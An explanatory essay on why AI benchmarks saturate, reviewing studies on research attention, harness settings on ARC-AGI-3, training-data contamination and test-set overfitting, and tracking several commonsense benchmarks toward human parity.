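Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks and linked each result to the researchers and institutions that produced it. Communities that kept working on a benchmark and combined several institutions were more likely to improve the state of the art. This suggests that sustained effort helps, though groups that persevere may also have more money and better computers. All 25 benchmarks were popular, so the study can't show what happens to benchmarks that get little attention.

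A much wider survey found that such benchmarks are common. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published scores. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* found that researchers working on the same task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020, although Ott and colleagues note that language research was an exception.

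Many old benchmarks have received hardly any attention. On a neglected benchmark, the best published score may come from the paper that introduced it. A plot of the gap then compares people with models from that year, even if current models would do far better. This makes some old benchmarks look harder than they are and weakens the relationship between age and gap in the plot. Missing records have the same effect. Ott and colleagues estimate that Papers With Code captured only about a third of the papers that set a new best score.

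Their data also show that progress is often uneven. They sorted 1,079 score histories from 654 benchmarks into three groups by shape:

- 460 rose fairly steadily.
- 378 rose quickly and then levelled off.
- 241 stayed nearly flat for a long time and then jumped.

Scores on a benchmark may stay flat because researchers lack a good enough method, because the benchmark has no room left for improvement, or because people have stopped working on it. Ott and colleagues call the last of these "research intensity stagnation". A score history alone doesn't show whether this is the cause.

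A jump can also come from research on other problems. Ott and colleagues give the example of transformers, a type of neural network that researchers developed for language and later applied to images. Such a method can raise scores on a vision benchmark. In the linear model, the resulting gain counts as general progress (p) rather than benchmark-specific effort.

Citations are an especially poor measure of effort. Ott and colleagues examined 365 papers that cite one of 20 benchmark datasets and found that only 14 (3.8%) reported a new best score. Most of the others reported no result on the benchmark. A citation count mainly measures how well known a benchmark is, which is related to but different from how much work it has received.

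### A test on 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues carried out the fullest test so far of whether age and attention go with saturation. Their 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old. For each one, they calculated a saturation index that depends on how close together the five best models are:

1. Take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, as fractions.
2. Estimate how much the difference between them could vary by chance. With n test questions, the standard error is SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].
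3. Divide the difference by the standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Calculate the index: S = exp(−R²).

If the five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As their scores spread out, the index falls towards 0. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high or very high when the index is at least 0.7. The table gives their figures for five benchmarks.

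| Benchmark | Test questions | Spread of the top five (points) | Standard error (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0.22 |

The index does not account for human scores or the remaining room for improvement. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although the best models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the models have similar scores but may still be far from the maximum.

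Scores can also keep rising on a benchmark with a high index. Akhtar and colleagues list top-five scores on GPQA Diamond from 82.9% to 87.7%, which give an index of at least 0.8, but GPT-5.2 later scored 92%.

Another limitation is that the formula uses √n, where the usual standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n to stop a few huge test sets from dominating the results. With n, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14 rather than 0.92. The order of the benchmarks is much the same under either choice, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stay in the same one of the paper's five bands, which run from very low to very high. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any statement about what share of benchmarks is saturated.

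### Age, citations and saturation

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The share was 42.9% among those under 24 months old and 54.5% among those over 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest. These differences are not statistically significant. If the three groups were about the same size, two or three benchmarks would account for the difference in shares.

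The paper nonetheless calls age the "strongest factor". This claim rests mainly on a regression in which age and test set size had more consistent effects than popularity or benchmark design features. The weak raw trend doesn't necessarily contradict it. If older benchmarks tend to have larger test sets, and larger test sets lower the index, differences in size would partly hide the effect of age until the regression controlled for them.

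However, the effect of test set size is partly built into the formula. If MATH-500 had 50,000 questions and the models had the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.42. The regression explains about 88% of the variation, but with only 60 benchmarks and so many properties, some of that fit may be due to chance, and the regression might predict new benchmarks much less well.

Akhtar and colleagues also tested three measures of attention. Benchmarks with more citations had a higher average index but also tended to be older. The table shows the results after controlling for age.

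| Measure of attention | Correlation with the index (ρ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Growth in citations | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Mentions in developers' reports | 0.05 | 0.73 |

They conclude that years of exposure to the same test explain saturation better than popularity does, but the results are too imprecise to rule out an effect of popularity. With about 60 benchmarks, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value between about zero and 0.45.

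The study's choice of benchmarks also makes an effect of attention harder to find. Of the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports by major developers, it kept only those that appeared in at least five reports. It then added some highly cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps in the sample, so it mostly compares well-known benchmarks with very well-known ones. It largely leaves out the neglected benchmarks that make up much of Ott and colleagues' data, and a comparison with those would be more likely to reveal an effect.

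The sample may also understate the effect of age. Developers have less reason to use a benchmark that no longer separates models, so many older benchmarks that had saturated completely would have dropped out before the study began. The old benchmarks that developers still mentioned between 2022 and 2025 could probably still separate models to some extent.

Private test sets could limit both exposure and tuning, since developers can't study questions they don't have. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, and they advise builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference.

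### Why effort is hard to separate from age

Even perfect counts of effort would not show whether attention closes the gap, because progress also affects effort. Researchers tend to leave a benchmark once machines have solved it. One system came so close to a perfect score on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks, that Storks and colleagues expected no new models to attempt it. A benchmark can have few submissions because it is solved, because people distrust it, as may have happened with the Story Cloze Test, or because nobody noticed it. These different reasons could produce the scatter at the low end of the 2019 submissions plot even if every attempt helped to close the gap.

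Progress can also attract researchers, as other groups may try to improve on a new method that works well on a benchmark. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that an improvement in the state of the art was a turning point for many members of a benchmark's research community. Popular benchmarks may therefore have small gaps partly because they were easy enough to allow early progress.

Age affects the gap partly through effort, so a regression that controls for effort removes that part of age's effect. Statisticians call this over-control. Age may then appear to hardly matter, when in fact it matters because of the work that comes with it.

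A poor proxy for effort causes the opposite error. Suppose that only effort closes gaps, that a benchmark receives one unit of effort a year on average, and that each unit reduces the gap by 1 point. The table shows the average results of regressing the gap on age and citations if citations measured effort with different amounts of random noise. Noise is the variance of the measurement errors divided by the variance of true effort among benchmarks of the same age.

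| Noise in citations | Effect credited to citations (points per unit) | Effect credited to age (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Effort appears to explain the whole effect when the data are perfect, but age appears to explain most of it when the data are very noisy, even though age only gives researchers more time to work in this example. Since only about one citing paper in 26 set a new best score in Ott and colleagues' sample, the last row may be closer to reality than the first. Akhtar and colleagues found a consistent effect of age and a weak one for citations, which is roughly what we would expect from this example. We would also expect those results if effort didn't matter, so the regression can't distinguish between the two explanations.

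A better test would follow each benchmark over time and check whether bursts of work come before rises in the score. Researchers could also look for benchmarks that attract attention for reasons largely unrelated to how easy they are. Ott and colleagues compared 20 of the most used datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least used. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, versus 20% of the unpopular ones. If benchmarks from famous institutions get more attention than equally hard ones from elsewhere, the difference in their later progress would estimate the effect of effort. However, famous institutions may also build different kinds of benchmarks, which could distort the estimate.

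Prizes can also direct attention to a benchmark. The ARC Prize is an annual competition on the ARC-AGI benchmarks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, about as many as in 2024. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

The 2025 result shows that thousands of attempts can still leave a benchmark far from solved. The jump a year later is harder to explain. The winning solutions are open source, so teams could build on earlier work, but they could probably also use better general models than the year before. Without knowing how the 2026 entries would have scored with 2025 models, we can't tell how much of the rise was due to effort on ARC-AGI-2 itself.

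### When general models improve everywhere

Counts of submissions and papers were a better measure of research effort in 2019, when researchers usually trained a separate model for each benchmark. Developers now train one general model and test it on dozens of benchmarks, including many that they never tried to improve on. This may be why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found little difference between recent benchmarks that major developers report and ones they don't.

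Attention can still affect scores through the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory and how the task is presented to it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on a coding benchmark, GPT-4o scored 23.2% with one harness and 38.8% with another. Developers' own results also tend to be a few points higher than the best results with open-source harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, scored 80.9% in its developer's test and 77.6% with an open-source harness.

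The differences are much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company investigated the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

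OpenAI raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. One kept the model's reasoning between actions, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%, so the new settings reduced the gap from about 35 points to about 10 without any change to the model.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, responded that it left out such settings to keep the comparison between companies fair, according to The Decoder. It later began reporting scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each company designed for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next major model scored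 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The pattern continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal notes that it used a provider adapter to do so. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

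| Model | Minimal setup (%) | Setup with OpenAI's memory features (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% depended on both a better model and a better harness. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar memory features, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role.

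It's debatable whether the difference between the two setups counts as benchmark-specific effort. OpenAI points out that it uses the same settings in its ordinary products, so it didn't design them for ARC-AGI-3. By that argument, the minimal setup understates what the models can do. This seems mostly right, especially when the models are compared with people, who can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But OpenAI found the problem only because it looked closely at a benchmark where its models did badly. On a benchmark that nobody examines, a similar handicap could last for years and make the gap look larger than it is.

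*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that people can raise a model's score on the benchmark without making the model better at anything else, either by putting detailed instructions into a harness or by training the model on many similar games. The official leaderboard therefore tries to discount gains from such benchmark-specific work.

The competition, by contrast, allows systems built for the benchmark. Faisal reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56% and could run offline. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the standard setup. The comparison is rough because the two results may not come from the same games, but it suggests that targeted work can still make up for a large difference in general ability.

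Models can now do some of this work themselves. In one ARC Prize test, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code, and it built separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had no such help.

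In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), each model wrote a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, used it to play five games and then revised it twice. Scores across the 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect. They improved more on those five games than on games the models had not used for development, so some of the gains were specific to the five. The usual proxies for research effort would not capture this work, because a model can rewrite its harness many times before anyone submits a result or publishes a paper.

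## Exposure: models that have already seen the test

Developers train language models on text from the web, which can include a public benchmark's questions, its official answers and discussions of both. Exposure is the presence of a benchmark's items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It can raise the model's score even if nobody has tried to improve performance on the benchmark. The human baseline doesn't change, so the gap shrinks.

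Older benchmarks have had more time to leak, and they are more likely to predate a model's training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training. A model with a 2021 cutoff can hardly have seen a benchmark written in 2023. Exposure therefore counts towards r in the linear model, and it also biases estimates of difficulty fitted to model scores.

Exposure probably explains little of the 2019 plot. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia rather than the open web, yet its gap with human performance differs even more between older and newer benchmarks than the best models' gap does. Exposure matters more for plots made after developers began to train on most of the public web.

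*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalysed an experiment with two models that differed only in whether their training text contained benchmark items. One copy of an item raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. Exposure could therefore raise scores on a famous benchmark, copied hundreds of times, far more than on an obscure one of the same age. Developers often try to remove known test items before training, but they can miss reworded copies.

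Even a partial memory can help a lot. Zhang and Stadie consider a model that has to predict an event, although its training data included reports from after the event. H is the probability it would have given without those reports, and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecast is then

P = (1 − w)·H + w·Y

where w is how far the leaked information moves the forecast towards the truth, from 0 to 1. This reduces the squared error by a share of w(2 − w). Suppose that the event happened and H is 40%, which gives a squared error of 0.36. If w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the error falls to 0.09, so half the leaked information removes three quarters of the error. When Zhang and Stadie trained a model on planted answers, the formula fitted roughly but overstated the effect on the hardest questions.

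### Overfitting without exposure

Researchers can overfit to a test set even if no model ever trains on it. If they keep whichever version of a model scores best, luck inflates its score, and the same can happen when a leaderboard receives many submissions. This overfitting requires people to work on the benchmark, whereas exposure can happen without anyone doing so. Removing test items from the training data therefore prevents exposure but not this kind of overfitting.

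ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images, are good places to look for overfitting, because researchers had tuned models on the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both. They repeated the original process as closely as they could, using the same image sources and giving labellers the same instructions. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test.

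Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the lower scores on the new tests, because the models' ranking hardly changed and newer models did not lose more than older ones. The best model on the original ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new one, while AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The better model's lead therefore grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. If much of that lead had come from tuning on the old images, it should have shrunk. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

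Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder than the originals. To test how much the choice of images matters, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photos. The versions differed in how often workers had picked each photo as an example of its category. Average scores were 11.8 points below the original on one version and 2.1 points above it on the version with the most frequently picked photos. They couldn't rule out that tuning had raised every model's score by the same amount.

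A seemingly minor choice moved scores by 14 points, which is as much as many estimates of the effect of exposure. Anyone who compares an old benchmark with a rebuilt one could therefore mistake the effect of such a choice for the effect of exposure.

### Twelve models and sixteen datasets

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) compares datasets released before and after developers collected each model's training data. The models are outdated, but the design is still useful. Because the collection dates differ, the same dataset can be old for one model and new for another, which is not possible in a plot of gaps by release year.

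One study tested 12 models, including five from the GPT-3 series, on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023, which gave 192 pairs of model and dataset. In 136 of them, the dataset came out before the model's training data was collected, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. The study gave the models either no worked examples or only a few.

For each pair of model and dataset, Li and Flanigan checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer. Models beat it more often on datasets released before their training data was collected, and the difference was significant at the 99% level. The researchers also asked the models to produce training examples from each dataset, which would suggest exposure. In 51 of the 56 pairs where the dataset was released later, the model produced none, and only one of those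 51 scores was significantly above the baseline.

Li and Flanigan tested the alternative explanation that the newer datasets were harder by measuring how well language models did after training on each dataset. These scores showed no trend with release year (R² = 0.001, so the year explained only 0.1% of the variation).

This check is useful but limited. The researchers had already removed tasks known to be hard for language models, such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems from 2021, so the flat trend applies only to the datasets they kept. Some of the newer datasets, which cover unusual material such as statements in wills and metaphors in headlines, may also be easy for a model that has trained on them but hard for one that has seen only a few examples. All 56 of the later pairs come from seven datasets, so two or three odd ones could have a large effect on the result.

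Between two successive versions in the GPT-3 series, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 but fell on newer ones. Difficulty is a less likely explanation here, because the datasets were the same for both versions. The later version may have trained on examples of the older tasks, which Li and Flanigan call task contamination. This can raise a score even if no test question leaks, because the model learns what the task looks like.

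A release date also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is new to a model. A monetary policy dataset came out after the GPT-3 models' official training data collection dates, yet the later versions did surprisingly well on it. Its makers had tested GPT-3 on it before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those queries for training.

### Programming problems and their copies on GitHub

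In March 2023, Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed up in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* by testing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 8,116 Codeforces problems and 837 from Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles. Both models had a training cutoff of September 2021.

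Both sites rate how difficult each problem is for people. Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They then fitted this regression:

pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × released after cutoff

On Codeforces, the pass rate is the share of test cases that the model's program passes. The regression estimates the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence separately for problems from before and after the cutoff.

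The table shows odds ratios for an increase of one unit, with GitHub presence on a logarithmic scale. A ratio of 1 means no effect. If a model passes 50% of the time, a one-unit increase raises this to 51.1% when the odds ratio is 1.045, and to 59.6% when it is 1.478.

| Site and model | Difficulty, before | Difficulty, after | GitHub presence, before | GitHub presence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
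| Codeforces, GPT-4 | 0.084 | 0.204 | 1.045 | 1.000 |
| Codeforces, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.115 | 0.228 | 1.025 | 1.014 |
| Project Euler, GPT-4 | 0.145 | none solved | 1.478 | none solved |
| Project Euler, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.165 | none solved | 1.277 | none solved |

GPT-4 had higher pass rates on Codeforces problems with a greater presence on GitHub, but only for problems released before the cutoff. If widely copied problems were simply easier for machines, the same pattern should appear in problems released after it. The 95% interval for those later problems is 0.986 to 1.014, which excludes the value of 1.045 for the earlier ones.

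The evidence for GPT-3.5-Turbo is weaker. Its interval after the cutoff, 0.998 to 1.030, includes the earlier value of 1.025, and its result for GitHub presence on Project Euler is not statistically significant. The Codeforces intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats test cases as separate trials even though one program often passes or fails many of them together.

The models had a lower pass rate on Codeforces problems that people found harder, both before and after the cutoff, so they weren't relying on memory alone. On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the 72 problems from after the cutoff. This fits memorisation, especially since the models had to give the answer directly instead of writing a program, but the newer problems may also have been harder. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could have affected both exposure and performance.

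This design is useful because exposure varies among problems of the same age. Researchers can use counts of copies to help separate exposure from age, and human ratings to hold difficulty roughly constant, though few benchmarks have both.

### A new version of a school maths test

Another way to measure exposure is to write new questions to the same recipe as an old benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems written by people without any help from language models. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, and then checked the match in three ways:

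- People tried to pick out the one new problem from a set of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two language models from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both.

The new problems were thus about as hard as the old ones, or slightly easier. But some models scored up to 8 points lower on them, and several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops. This relationship explains about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36), so exposure is probably only part of the reason.

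The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both versions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have been more careful with training data, or that the models were good enough to solve the problems without remembering them. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the data for that model alone.

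Gap plots use the best score on each benchmark, so exposure affects them only if it changes that score. On GSM8K, exposure mostly raised the scores of weaker models, so it would have had little effect on the gap in 2024. It could have a much larger effect on a benchmark that the best models can't yet solve without help from memory.

It's hard to separate exposure from ability by comparing models on one benchmark. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimated exposure to a tax law benchmark at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. When the models answered one type of question directly, Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 85.7%. But Gemini 3 Pro is also newer and stronger, so it might have scored higher without any exposure.

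### Dated problem sets

Builders can limit exposure by keeping a test private, although Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks. They can also keep adding new problems with known dates, as LiveCodeBench does with problems from programming contests on LeetCode and other sites. In *LiveCodeBench* (2024), Jain, Han and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems dating from after August 2023. GPT-4o's scores also fell on LeetCode problems dating from about autumn 2023, its training cutoff. In *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), DeepSeek's own developers had reported higher scores on contests from July and August 2023 and warned of possible exposure.

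But the later contests might have been harder. To account for this, Zhang and Stadie compared each model with others whose training cutoffs were in 2025. Those models could have seen all the problems from around the dates tested, so harder contests should lower their scores too. Relative to them, GPT-4o's score fell by 9.0 points at its own cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its own. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested. This is some of the best evidence that exposure raised real models' scores, because neither harder problems nor a general trend would produce a drop specifically at each model's own cutoff.

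Zhang and Stadie also show why simply comparing scores before and after the cutoff isn't enough to show exposure. They tested five leading models on forecasting questions about events that were settled only after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did better on the older questions. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes less useful as time passes. They prove that however many scores are collected, this effect can't be separated from exposure without outside information, much as age can't easily be separated from release year. The effect should matter less for maths, where recent news rarely helps.

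With suitable comparison models, most signs of exposure in the newer models disappeared. The exception was GPT-5.5, whose forecasting scores dropped significantly at its cutoff in December 2025. The tests could have missed smaller effects in the other models.

Yearly maths competitions allow a different kind of control, because human contestants' results show how hard each year's problems were. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. If the top 10% of contestants do equally well in both years, a model at their level should too. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than this method predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous competition, as we would expect if exposure was the cause.

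But AIME has only 30 problems a year. For a model that can solve 60% of such problems, luck in which ones appear typically moves the score by about 9 points. All the models face the same problems, so a lucky set could raise many scores at once. The better results of many models in 2024 are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, although luck can hardly explain a difference of 40 points.

New problems can also resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues found that similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems were online before the competition. Most of these problems were easy, and the researchers think the overlap had little effect on the results.

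Another study, *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026), gives one model's AIME scores by year: 60.0% on the problems from 2022, 57.3% on 2023, 67.9% on 2024, 52.5% on 2025 and 56.7% on the first half of the 2026 competition. Of the 135 problems, 55 overlapped with training or validation data, and the researchers also made a cleaner test without them. All but one of the 55 were from 2022 or 2023, yet the model did best on 2024. Any effect of exposure was too small to distinguish from the other differences between years.

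MathArena has since retired its competition problems, partly because models had become too good at them and partly over concerns about exposure. Most of its current questions come from new research papers and are replaced after a few months. Models take the tests without internet access, since they could otherwise look up the papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that models almost always do about equally well on questions from before and after their release. This is reassuring, but the questions are too new to show what happens to a benchmark that has been public for years.

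Scores on these fresh questions have also risen quickly. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that the best model of May 2025 would score 17.6% on the current set, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6%. Exposure can't plausibly explain most of that increase, so models must have improved a lot in general.

### When scores do not drop after the cutoff

Several studies have looked for a drop after the cutoff and found none. In *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), models judged whether claims from materials science were feasible, and did almost equally well on claims from papers published before and after their cutoffs. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover published findings. It found no consistent advantage for older findings of similar difficulty, but with only 40 tasks it could easily have missed a moderate effect of exposure. On the easy tasks, for example, an agent using o4-mini scored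 64.6 for findings published before the cutoff and 42.1 for later ones, with a margin of 21.4 on the later score.

Scores can also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. *LeetCodeDataset* (2025) tracked models on 256 programming problems released after July 2024. Three of the models' scores rose and fell in similar ways from month to month, which the researchers attribute mainly to changes in difficulty. Someone studying a single model could easily mistake one of these swings for a sign of exposure.

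The most informative counter-evidence comes from *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a language model write 1,643 questions based on maths and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models answered them, and accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher for papers from after the cutoff. The researchers then blanked out important words in abstracts from the same collection of papers and had three models fill them in. These models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on abstracts from after the cutoff.

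The wording of the questions therefore seems to matter. When the researchers had a language model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, the clear drop after the cutoff disappeared. They also studied 40 papers known to be in the training data of an open model, OLMo 2. A method for tracing a model's answers to its training data ranked the right paper first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for questions written by a language model.

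So a model can have seen the source of a question and still gain little from it if the wording has changed enough. *Test of Time* warns that the lack of a drop doesn't rule out exposure. Old benchmarks are especially vulnerable because researchers usually keep the original wording, which is the wording most likely to be in the training data.

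## The same benchmarks followed over time

The questions on a fixed benchmark don't get harder, so following one benchmark for several years shows how much of the gap between human and machine performance closes with time. A shrinking gap doesn't by itself show whether the cause was work on that benchmark or general improvement in models, but some benchmarks have results from both systems developed for them and general-purpose models.

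The table follows five benchmarks on which machines scored, or seemed to score, well below human level in 2019. Three of them were introduced that year, so their 2019 scores are their launch scores.

| Benchmark | Human (%) | Score in 2019 (%) | Best later score on record (%) | Human parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 86.5 to 96.5 | 72.5 | 90.1 | November 2019, but only on the lowest human score |
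| WinoGrande | 94.0 | 79.1 | 96.1 | By February 2022 |
| AlphaNLI | 92.9 | 68.9 | 93.2 | Around late 2022 |
| Cosmos QA | 94.0 | 68.4 | 91.8 | None on record |
| Story Cloze Test | 100 | 91.8 | – | None on record |

Scores on the Winograd Schema Challenge barely changed for eight years. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the first system to beat chance on the whole standard collection scored 57.1% in 2018. By November 2019 the best score was 90.1%. A straight line from 2010 to 2019 would show a gain of about 4 points a year, which doesn't match the actual change in any year.

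Whether 90.1% counts as parity depends on which human score is used. One study found that people scored 92.1%, and another found 86.5%, which Kocijan and colleagues call anomalously low. WinoGrande's crowd workers scored 96.5%. Machines had passed only the lowest of these. The comparison is clearer on SuperGLUE's version of the challenge, where people score 96.1% according to Kocijan and colleagues. *ST-MoE* (2022), a paper on a large Google language model, reports 96.6% for its own model and lists an earlier best of 97.3%, so machines had reached parity on this version by February 2022 at the latest.

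WinoGrande was designed to stay difficult until machines had common sense, but a model passed the human score about two and a half years after its launch. Machine scores rose from 79.1% at launch to 91.3% in 2021, and ST-MoE reached 96.1% in February 2022, 2.1 points above people. ST-MoE's score comes from the development questions, which researchers can use to tune a model, so it may slightly overstate the lead.

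In AlphaNLI, a system picks the likelier of two explanations for what happened between two events. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) reported 68.9% for the best model and 91.4% for people, and later papers use a human score of 92.9%. *Embarrassingly Simple Performance Prediction for Abductive Natural Language Inference* (February 2022) described a leading result as approaching that score. Wizwand, a site that collects published scores, now lists 93.2% on its page *SOTA Abductive Natural Language Inference benchmarks and papers with code* for UD+, a model from *A Universal Discriminator for Zero-Shot Generalization* (November 2022). Models therefore probably matched people about three years after the benchmark's launch, though UD+'s lead of 0.3 points is negligible.

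Cosmos QA has no recorded date when machines matched people. Its questions are about things that everyday stories leave unsaid, such as why someone did something. *Cosmos QA* (2019) reported 94% for people and 68.4% for machines, slightly above the 67.1% in the 2019 survey. By 2021 the best model scored 91.8%, and *UL2* (2022) still cited the same researchers for the best result. The Allen Institute for AI closed its leaderboards to new entries in spring 2025, according to a notice on its *SciTail* page. Current models would very likely beat 94%, but the highest publicly recorded score is 2.2 points below that.

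*Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (2017) reports a human score of 100% on the Story Cloze Test, so machines can't score higher than people. Matching them would take a perfect score, which a single wrong official answer would prevent. The best machine score rose from 75.2% in 2017, by Schwartz and colleagues, to 91.8% in May 2019. The remaining gap of 8.2 points may be due as much to the human baseline as to the machines.

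### Targeted training or better general models

Changing the format greatly improved scores on the GLUE version of the Winograd schemas, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on it than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Researchers then targeted the task by turning its items back into pronoun questions and training models on similar material. The best score reached 89.0% in June 2019, about 7 points below the human score.

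GPT-3, a general model with no special training on Winograd schemas, scored 88.3% on the standard collection in 2020, only 1.8 points below the best specially trained model. The sentences had been on the web for nine years by then, so seeing them in its training data may have helped GPT-3.

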